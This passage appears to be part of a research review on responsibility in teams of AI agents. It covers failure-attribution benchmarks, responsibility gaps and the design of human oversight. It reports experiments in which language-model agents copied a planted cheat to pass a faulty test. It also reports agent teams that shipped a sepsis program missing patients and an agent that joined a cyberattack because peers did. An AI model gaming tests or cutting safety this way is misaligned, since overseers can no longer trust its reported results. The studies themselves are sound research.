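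All of these experiments used artificial tasks, and Vaid's covered only programming problems with one faulty test. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives some evidence from a real cyberattack, in which an OpenAI agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But agents were unlikely to find the message board they shared unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that joined may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave, so the incident does not show how strongly its peers influenced the agent.

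### Whether diffusion of responsibility explains it

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. This is a claim about behavior, whereas the formal property of the same name depends only on who could have prevented an outcome. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes the original experiment as placing a participant in an emergency with zero, one or four other bystanders.

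Vaid found no sign that diffusion of responsibility made agents in larger teams more likely to cheat. When the record was empty, so no agent had set an example, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. However, the rule against cheating applied to each agent personally, and diffusion is more likely when a duty belongs to nobody in particular.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a duty of that kind. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

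With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

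That figure is suggestive but not an experimental result, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not control whether a team tested its program. The language model that classified the behavior also had information about how each program had performed, which may have affected its classifications. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

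Another, simpler explanation is the division of the task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes similar failures partly to this division, which leaves each agent reasoning about a narrow problem and losing sight of wider ethical limits. A coder who stays within an assigned module may simply be following instructions.

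One comparison supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix problems anywhere in the program did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Giving that responsibility to one coder helped much more, though not equally for every model. Narrow instructions alone would not explain this difference. But the chosen coder also had safety as a specific assignment, so the benefit may have come from having a clear job rather than from being solely responsible.

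Other studies use the terms from human psychology more loosely. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ran 22,500 trials in which models saw wrong answers from simulated peers. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answers. Shehata and Li acknowledge that their setup does not separate diffusion of responsibility from conformity. Testing for a bystander effect would require peers that are present but give no answer.

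Even a close match with human behavior could be misleading, because models are trained on text about the famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials, found that some classic effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and that one never appeared. The paper's planned bystander experiments had not yet taken place.

### Who answers for a copied cheat

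Vaid's planted records allow an estimate of how often an example was a but-for cause of the cheating that followed. Of every 100 GPT-4.1 agents that saw one accepted cheat, about 86 cheated. Without the example, about 9 would have cheated. The example was therefore a but-for cause of cheating for at least 77 of the 86. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it was a but-for cause for at least 52 of 96. These averages can't show which agents would have cheated anyway.

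Blaming only the agent that copied the cheat leaves out the agent that set the example. Strategic responsibility also leaves out that first agent, because its refraining from cheating would not have guaranteed that its teammates did the same. The first agent can still be blameworthy if it expected others to read and copy its work.

Responsibility also depends on who accepted the cheat. In most of the experiments an automated check accepted it, so the question is whether the people who set up the check share the blame. They told agents that passing the visible tests was enough, and one of those tests was wrong. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it also passes hidden tests. If that would have been easy to do, the people who left it out are more to blame.

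None of this excuses the agent that copied, and its responsibility need not be smaller because others share it. The agent's instructions forbade the cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same fault after seeing the same kind of record.

Agents that behaved honestly but stayed silent may also bear some responsibility. In one experiment, a single cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated when one honest teammate posted a warning, and only 2 when two honest teammates posted one. But the warning had to come early. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was still unlabeled, and 82% if it had already been labeled "accepted."

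## Finding the cause of a failure in a team of language-model agents

Vaid planted the examples that the agents saw in the experiments, and so could show what made them cheat. But when a team of agents gives a wrong answer, developers usually have only a log of what each agent wrote, which can run to more than 100 steps. Failure attribution means working out from this log which agent caused the failure and at which step.

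### The earliest decisive error

Most researchers use the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Agents take turns, so each step belongs to one agent. A mistake is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with all earlier steps unchanged. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is treated as the cause of the failure.

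This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In case A of the river example, where the fish die only if both factories pollute, only the factory that polluted first would be at fault. The rule gives every log a single right answer, which makes scoring easy, but it doesn't show that the later factory did less harm.

The definition is less clear about what happens after the corrected step. In an ordinary but-for test, the other agents carry on as they would have done, including any mistakes they would have made. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would repair every later mistake too, so the first mistake in any failed run would be decisive, however minor. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target but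 lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step, which is closer to the but-for test.

### A planner, a researcher and a verifier

Suppose someone asks a team of three agents how much waste two factories released last year. Factory 1 released 40 tonnes and Factory 2 released 30, so the correct answer is 70. The planner forgets Factory 2 and tells the researcher to look up only Factory 1. The researcher finds the right page but misreads 40 as 14. The verifier's only job is to check that the answer is in tonnes, so the team answers 14.

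If the planner had remembered Factory 2, the team would have answered 44, because the researcher would still have misread the first figure. If the researcher had read the figure correctly, the team would have answered 40, because the planner would still have forgotten Factory 2. Both answers are wrong, so neither mistake is a but-for cause, and the run has no decisive error even though two agents made mistakes.

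As in case B of the river, correcting either mistake would make the other decisive, so the planner and the researcher each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Benchmarks that require one culprit need a further rule for such cases. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out laboratory experiments, selects the earliest cause that was enough for failure by itself, which here is the planner's mistake. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. If an answer closer to 70 counts as a smaller failure, this is also the planner's mistake, because correcting it gives 44, while correcting the researcher's gives 40. But if Factory 2 had released only 20 tonnes, the right answer would be 60, and correcting the planner's mistake would give 34. *DCFA* would then select the researcher's mistake, although neither agent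 had behaved differently.

Failures with several independent causes are also hard to diagnose in practice. The method described in *AgentEval* (2026) named the wrong cause 28% of the time, and 41% of those errors occurred where independent earlier failures affected the same step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that harm can also come from a combination of individually reasonable actions, in which case there may be no faulty step to find.

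### When a verifier should have caught the mistake

Now suppose the verifier's instructions tell it to repeat the search and correct any errors, but it approves the answer without looking. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs published in April 2026, in which the fault is assigned to the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake, the mistake still counts as recoverable, and the fault lies with the agent that failed to catch it. In the paper's example, one agent makes up a fact, a verifier misses it two steps later, and the annotators blame the verifier.

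The two benchmarks can therefore disagree about the same log:

| Agents that made mistakes | Corrections that would be enough alone | Earliest decisive error | TraceElephant's rule | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and researcher (verifier checks only units) | none | none | planner | 1/2 each |
| Researcher and verifier | either | researcher | verifier | 1 each |
| All three | the verifier's | verifier | verifier | verifier 1, the others 1/2 each |

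When only the researcher and the verifier make mistakes, both are but-for causes. The researcher is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule because it acted first, but the verifier is responsible under TraceElephant's rule because it missed the last assigned chance to correct the error. A method that follows one rule perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on this log under the other.

TraceElephant's rule depends on what the agents had a duty to do, as well as on what caused the failure. The last agent to act could nearly always have written the right answer, so failure is seldom strictly inevitable before the last step. The rule can pick an earlier step only because it excludes corrections that nobody had a duty to make.

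The rule also assumes that the verifier could do its job. A verifier with no access to the web may not be able to tell a made-up fact from a true one. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, it would then lack a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, and the fault might lie with whoever designed the team. TraceElephant's logs include each agent's instructions and inputs, so annotators can investigate this, but the rule mentions only what the verifier was responsible for.

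The assumption that a checker's duty removes the first agent's responsibility is the hardest to accept. Few people would excuse an accountant who invented a figure just because the auditor missed it. The rule makes more sense as advice about what to fix, since a better verifier would catch other mistakes too. It would be a poor basis for rewards in training, because a researcher whose work always went to a verifier would have little reason to be careful.

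### Reading the log

The simplest method is to give a language model the log and ask it which agent was at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of this method on their Who&When benchmark. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams that a program had assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Their main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

When the model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7% of the time, worse than choosing at random. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, it found the right step 14.2% of the time but the right agent only 32%. When it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake, its results mostly fell in between.

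Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because agents act more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Finding the cause also depends on what the log contains. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read, so it can be impossible to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from this record. In their own benchmark, giving a model the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised its accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent responsible and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step where the failure occurred.

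### Tracing how steps depend on each other

Long logs contain many harmless slips, so several methods first work out which steps affected which. In Wang and colleagues' method, a model lists the visible slips and builds a graph around them. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses the graph to propose which step caused the failure. The method then follows the arrows in both directions from that step, looking for corrections that would improve the final answer more.

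To estimate these improvements, the method corrects the log one step at a time from the beginning, and a model predicts the outcome after each correction. A step's score is how much correcting it improves the predicted outcome, given all the earlier corrections. In the example with two mistakes, correcting the planner leaves the answer wrong, and then correcting the researcher makes it right. If only a fully right answer counts, the researcher gets the entire score, whereas the Shapley value would give each agent half. But Wang and colleagues score an answer by how similar its text is to the right one, so the planner might get some of the score too.

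In one log that Wang and colleagues analyzed, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a short computer program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators, another passed them on without checking, and a third used them to make up an answer. Their method attributed the failure to the third agent, because correcting its step would have helped most.

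Liao and colleagues' method instead starts at the end of the log, finds the step where the failure becomes visible, and traces back through the steps that supplied the information used in that step. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. It also searches separately for loops in which agents keep repeating something that does not work.

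Each search produces up to two suspects, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. If several would have, the model applies rules for dividing responsibility between agents. For example, they distinguish an agent that introduces an error from one that merely carries out a faulty instruction. This method, like TraceElephant's rule, therefore includes assumptions about agents' duties.

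The search for loops matters most for automatically assembled teams. Without it, the method's accuracy at finding the right step in their logs fell from 50% to 33%.

### Testing explanations one by one

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of possible kinds of error rather than a list of agents. For each kind, a model reads the whole log and judges whether the log supports, contradicts or leaves open the hypothesis that such an error occurred, for example that some agent departed from the task's requirements. If the log supports the hypothesis, the model looks for the agents responsible and may name more than one. In the waste example, it could report both the planner's omission and the researcher's misreading. But it can find only the kinds of error on its list, and it still judges whether an error affected the outcome by reading the log.

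The method in *DoVer* (2025) tests its hypotheses by changing the suspected step and rerunning the team from there. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the method accepts a change that leads to success in two of three reruns. The method does test a but-for claim, but it would reject both hypotheses in the waste example because neither correction is enough alone. *Repairs for Whom?* also mentions a newer method that changes several steps at once, which could find the pair of corrections.

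*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that treats the run as a structural causal model. The method has an agent redo one step many times and measures how the chance of failure changes. When steps interact, it divides the credit using the Shapley value, which would give the planner and the researcher half each. Its developer has checked its accuracy only on artificial cases with known causes.

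Rerunning requires a system that can save its state and restart from the middle of a task. It also takes more computation than reading the log, so Chen and colleagues used it only to check up to three possible causes that a model had already picked out from the log. This raised the accuracy of identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### The best scores of 2026

The best results of 2026 are well above those of 2025, especially for finding the right step. The highest are in *ASCon*, where Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to combine information about each step with information about the agent that took it. They tested it on TracerTraj, a benchmark with program-generated labels.

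| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three (2025) | Who&When, all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | not measured | 24.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, assembled teams | not measured | 53.2% |
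| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

These scores are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave their methods the right answer to the task, which makes mistakes easier to spot, while Liao and colleagues did not. The scores also depend on the kind of team. Logs from the hand-designed team average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the assembled teams, so there are many more steps a method could wrongly pick.

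Small leads also mean little with so few logs. Liao and colleagues' method found the right step in the hand-designed team's logs 3.45 percentage points more often than the previous best method, or in two more of the 58 runs. Their best results came from GPT-4o, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. However, the method was less accurate with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, so a newer model does not always help.

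### Whether the labels are right

The reliability of an accuracy score depends on the labels used to calculate it. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling Who&When, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In many runs, several agents had made mistakes and the experts had to choose the most serious one, a choice that Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed.

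Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement before any discussion. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.72 for the choice of agent and 0.64 for the choice of step, so three people with the full record and a shared rule still often chose different steps.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that one label per failure is the wrong goal. Three experts marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in 289 runs, without being told what a correct strategy would look like. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Experts might disagree, for example, about whether an agent was wrong to start by writing code instead of searching the web.

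In and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found models bad at this task largely because their benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their evidence is indirect. They scored models on how well the models ranked the suspicious steps, and every model beat a random ranking, but that score cannot be compared with the percentage of steps that a model names exactly. The experts' disagreement also doesn't show that they were all right, because they judged from the logs and some of the steps they marked may have made no difference.

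Researchers can also get labels by creating the failures. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, was built by replaying the beginning of successful runs and then inserting one error into each. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 12,326 such labels. Inserting the error gives much better evidence that the labeled step caused the failure. But inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, and a benchmark with one inserted error per run can't test how a method handles a run with two.

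Some labels can also be guessed without analyzing the failure. Naagarajan and Streif reported in 2026 that always naming the last step as the cause is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks, but close to chance for failures whose cause a rerun had confirmed. This shortcut can't work equally well everywhere, because most errors by the hand-designed teams in TraceElephant come early.

### Whether anyone reran the failure

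Many methods define a cause by what would have happened otherwise but never test that outcome. Liao and colleagues ask a model whether a correction would have worked, and Wang and colleagues have a model predict the new outcome. Agreement with expert labels does not replace such a test, because the experts who labeled Who&When were also judging what would have happened.

Chen and colleagues rerun the team after correcting a mistake, but they watch only the next three steps. They found that a correction often did not lead to eventual success, because the system had other weaknesses. Their reruns can therefore show that a correction improved the next few steps, but not that the original mistake was decisive.

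Even a full rerun can mislead if it does not restore the original situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored each state five times, the five copies always behaved alike. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original.

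This is like replaying a card game with a reshuffled deck. The problem's practical importance is still unclear, because the final result was the same in every case and the experiment used no language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how closely any earlier method's restored runs matched the originals.

### Whether finding the culprit helps

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes a failed run succeed, without using expert labels. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The experimenters restore the situation just before that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the original action, then subtract its success rate from the replacement's, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help.

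In one study, 13 models tried to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated online store. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. Some of these might have needed two separate corrections, or they might just have been difficult.

This is good evidence that a diagnosis can be useful, but each run involved a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models could identify which agent in a team caused a failure. As Canale and Soulis note, a repair can also succeed without identifying the original cause. In the waste example, a verifier that repeated the search could make the run succeed without anyone knowing who had made the first mistake.

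A model can be good at diagnosing failures but bad at preventing them. In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of the five models at live supervision. It scored 14.5 points lower when supervising than when diagnosing the same runs.

Rescuing a failed run is also different from making a team better at its next task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that sorted failures into 14 types and reported that changes to the design of agent teams improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. This suggests that studying failures can help, but the changes applied to whole systems, so they do not show the value of naming the right agent in a particular run. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that most existing systems cannot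 use a correct diagnosis to reorganize the team or change its members' roles.

Developers may learn more from many uncertain diagnoses than from one. Zhang and colleagues' three methods often identified the wrong agent in individual runs, but all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall in the hand-designed team. Developers can use that result to decide which agent to improve first, though not to determine which one was at fault in a particular case.

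## Responsibility shared between people and AI systems

An investigator may identify which AI agent caused a failure and still not know who should be held responsible. The agent has no money to pay a victim, and its developer, owner and user can each say that they did not choose what it did.

### When nobody controlled the machine

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the gap that List wants regulators to close. It arises when no person had enough control over what a learning machine did, and the machine cannot be held responsible for it either. This makes it different from the gaps that voting rules and other procedures can leave.

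Matthias starts from the usual rule that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. A machine's instructions give its operator this knowledge and control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the operator is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

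Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. In one of his examples, an elevator system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. The manufacturers could not have predicted either event, because both depended on what the machine learned after it was sold. They also could not have removed every error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

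Matthias argues that society cannot close the responsibility gap by having an expert check every decision. People want a program that diagnoses lung cancer for use where no pathologist is available. Other machines, such as those that control a nuclear power plant, act too fast for anyone to check. He thinks society will not give such machines up, so it has to find another way of dealing with the gap.

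In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the argument to current AI agents, which can hire people through online job platforms. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pays several people to do small jobs that together amount to a crime. The workers may not know they are contributing to a crime. The user did not ask for one, the developer could not predict one, and the law does not treat the agent as a person. Krook proposes changing the law to close this gap in responsibility, partly by making users and workers liable for commonly known risks even if they intended no harm.

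### Whether the gap exists

Matthias's argument is weakest where he infers that nobody is responsible for an act because nobody could have predicted it. He concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter. He also says that statistics about a machine's performance do not help, because they cannot rule out an error.

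Yet blame for taking a risk usually requires only a probability of harm. Suppose the manufacturer knew that an elevator had a 20% chance of leaving someone waiting for half an hour at some point in a year, and that a simple limit on waiting times would have reduced this to 1%, at a cost of 5. With N at 100, the manufacturer's blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is 0.19 × 95/100, or about 0.18, even though nobody could have predicted the day or the floor. If no better design existed, the manufacturer's blameworthiness would be 0, and the long wait would be an accident like the one in the sandstorm.

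Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that one exists, which is shared by those who want to stop using autonomous machines and those who want to bridge the gap. Kiener (2025) agrees that AI makes responsibility harder to assign, but argues that the problem is "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps exist, but argues that some are welcome and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they make such gaps possible.

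We can fill much of the responsibility gap Matthias described by holding people responsible for their earlier decisions to build, sell and use the machine. But many small faults may still not account for the whole harm, as List argued about companies.

### How people judge a driver and an AI assistant

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied how people assign responsibility when a person and an AI system fail together. They showed 50 online participants 16 simulated drives to work on a small grid of streets. The human driver knew which roads were closed but not which were congested, and the AI assistant knew the reverse. Neither knew about accidents. At some point, the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. The car arrived late every time, and participants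 rated the human's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100.

The drives came in pairs with identical routes and decisions. They differed only in the traffic on roads the car did not take, so a different decision by the human would have got the car there on time in one drive but not the other. Participants gave the human about 6.5 points more responsibility when a different decision would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero. They also gave the human more responsibility when the decision was poor given what the human knew at the time. The AI's rating did not depend on this.

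Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled the human's responsibility as

a + b × E + c × S + d × E × S

where S is the chance that the opposite decision would have succeeded, and E is how much one would have expected the human to make that decision, given what the human knew. The other four numbers came from fitting the model to the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings for the 16 drives, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long the human drove.

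The full model also did best on ratings left out of the fitting, but a model with E alone did almost as well and one with S alone did worst. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about what the human had reason to do than about whether it would have worked. This is closer to blameworthiness than to the but-for test. But participants differed a lot. Driving time was the best predictor for 21 of the 50, and the full model was the best for only 3.

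Driving time alone predicted the AI's average ratings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96), although these ratings varied little. Participants may have judged the person by how good their choice was and the machine by how much of the driving it did. However, only the human could decide who drove, so the difference may come from their roles rather than from one being a machine. Replacing the AI with a human assistant in the same role would help settle this.

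On average, participants held the human more responsible than the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, which found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. If the same is true outside experiments, a company could deflect blame from its AI system by giving a person the final say, even if that person had little ability to change the outcome.

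### What each party should have foreseen

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a rule for assigning responsibility in a common arrangement where an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They object that methods based on actual causation or the Shapley value give more blame to whoever contributes most to a task. For example, an AI system that reads 950 of 1,000 X-rays might get most of the blame for errors just because it read most of the X-rays.

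This complaint is only partly fair. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide what members could have done to prevent a harm, not how much work they did. For support, Qi and colleagues cite a paper on a different problem, how to use the Shapley value to explain which inputs influence a model's predictions.

They also object that existing measures use the real probabilities, when an AI system should have to meet a standard of what it ought to have considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula already allows this, but Qi and colleagues turn the idea into a specific rule. For each error, they ask whether the person would have made it too if the person had decided the case alone, and whether the AI asked for help. They tested the rule on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, some of them from patients with pneumonia:

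| Would the person alone also have erred? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the person | 2 |
| yes | no | the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking | 83 |
| no | no | the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking | 73 |

Asking for help would not have prevented the 83 errors in the second row. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and its designer responsible for them, because an AI system should always consider that a person might do better. By this rule, the AI and its designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although their failure to ask caused only 73 under the but-for test.

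The "doctor" in this test was a stronger AI model, so the results do not show how often a real doctor would have erred. Qi and colleagues also compared the whole arrangement with the stronger model alone. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the sick patients and raises few false alarms. The stronger model scored 0.896 alone, and the whole arrangement scored 0.831. They treat the 0.065 difference as the blameworthiness of introducing the weaker AI.

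Qi and colleagues' other case study examines the grading of essays written by eighth-grade students. Two people normally score each essay from 1 to 6, and their scores are added together. The researchers replaced one of the graders with GPT-4. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the new grades agreed with the reference grades at 0.478, so the researchers put the new system's blameworthiness at 0.522. This treats the reference grades as correct, so any disagreement counts against the new system, even if GPT-4 sometimes graded an essay more fairly.

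A more serious weakness of the rule is that a designer could escape responsibility by passing everything to a person. If the AI in the X-ray test had asked for help with every image, the 73 avoidable errors would have disappeared, but at least 85 errors would have remained, and the doctor would have been responsible for all of them. The rule doesn't account for how many cases a person can properly examine, and it has no separate category for errors that a doctor makes only because the AI's suggestion was misleading.

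### Real and nominal control

A person can fairly be held responsible for a shared decision only if the system leaves that person enough knowledge and power to change the outcome. This follows from the conditions Dastani and Yazdanpanah take from Braham and van Hees, which include a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Dastani and Yazdanpanah add that ignorance can be an excuse, but not if the agent could have obtained the missing information. In their example, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian hidden by a building might still be responsible if it could have detected the pedestrian by requesting data from another car or a camera on the building.

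The same applies to a person who supervises an AI system. A doctor who ignores a clear warning has no excuse, but a doctor who sees only a score and an "approve" button may have a good one.

A supervisor with every formal power can still lose control if the workload is too heavy. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check only 96 and has to approve the other 304 more or less on trust. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how people in this position come to rely too much on the system, tire of repeated requests and eventually lose the skills to check its work.

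| Design | What the person knows | What the person can change | Who can fairly answer for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has the evidence, enough time and the power to reject, stop or undo | enough to judge | the outcome | the reviewer, along with the designer |
| Reviewer can approve but not stop or undo | possibly a lot | very little | the designer |
| Reviewer has full powers but too many cases | little about most cases | a few cases | whoever set the workload |
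| Operator has an off switch but cannot see what the system plans | almost nothing | the outcome, but only by guessing | mainly the designer |
| AI asks only when unsure | the cases it passes on | only those cases | the reviewer for those, the designer for the rest |

The framework recommends giving reviewers the authority to pause work, withdraw an agent's access to tools and reverse its actions. It also recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles, using automatic rules for minor, reversible actions, and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

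An organization can test whether its reviewers have control by adding known errors to the material they review. Suppose they catch 90% of these errors when they have plenty of time but only 30% on an ordinary day. The workload then accounts for most of the errors they miss, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for all of them. If events move too fast for any reviewer, the designer can build in a delay or limit what the system may do. If the designer does neither, responsibility has to rest with the people who chose to use the system.

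Regulators have begun to connect duties with the means to carry them out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a code under which companies that provide general-purpose AI models must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The companies must also give the people responsible suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code applies to the companies' own staff, but not to a nurse or clerk who uses the model elsewhere.

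### Agents run by different organizations

When agents from several organizations work together, no single organization has all the records or controls all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 report by an Australian research institute for the country's government, distinguishes between finding which agent caused an outcome (causal attribution) and finding the person or organization that authorized the agent's action (principal attribution).

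In one of the framework's examples, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realizes that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. It is clear which agent made the deal but less clear whether the company authorized it, since the company did set the original limit and the seller could not have known about the change. The agent could have avoided the problem by checking its authority again just before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

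Even within one organization, it can be impossible to tell which person an AI agent was acting for. Several people may share the account the agent uses, or the agent may serve many people without recording who asked for what. These problems have known technical solutions, such as giving each agent its own identity and linking that identity to a named owner.

Causal attribution can fail in three ways:

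- **Traceability.** The record of what happened is incomplete or in pieces.
- **Classification.** The record is complete, but it is hard to tell which step was decisive.
- **Diffuse causation.** No step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

The framework treats the first two as problems that better record-keeping would solve. This is too optimistic about classification, because even with a complete log, the best methods for finding a decisive step often choose the wrong one.

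The framework's example of diffuse causation is a group of shopping agents that all switch to a company when it lowers its price slightly. The company responds to the rush by raising its price, and the agents all move on to the next company. Suppose 1,000 simultaneous switches are enough to disrupt the market, and 1,500 agents switch. One agent's switch would be decisive only if 500 others held back, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/501. Under the framework, only the agents as a set can be responsible for such an outcome. The 1/501 figure would be a poor reason to blame any one agent.

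Better rules can help even if nobody is to blame. Organizations can decide beforehand who is accountable for each part of a system, so they do not have to find a culprit afterwards. A marketplace can also delay transactions or pause trading when too many agents act at once.

Traceability is harder across organizations because each keeps its own records. The framework recommends a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each organization signs the record of what its agents did. A signature commits the organization to its account but does not prove the account is true.

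On the open internet, there may be no one to issue identities to agents. An agent that behaves badly can return under another name, and one agent can pose as many. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Paying victims before dividing the blame

A victim should not have to wait for compensation until experts agree on each party's share of the blame. Joint and several liability, the rule that let the owner of the broken bottle recover the full $100 from Suzy, avoids this delay.

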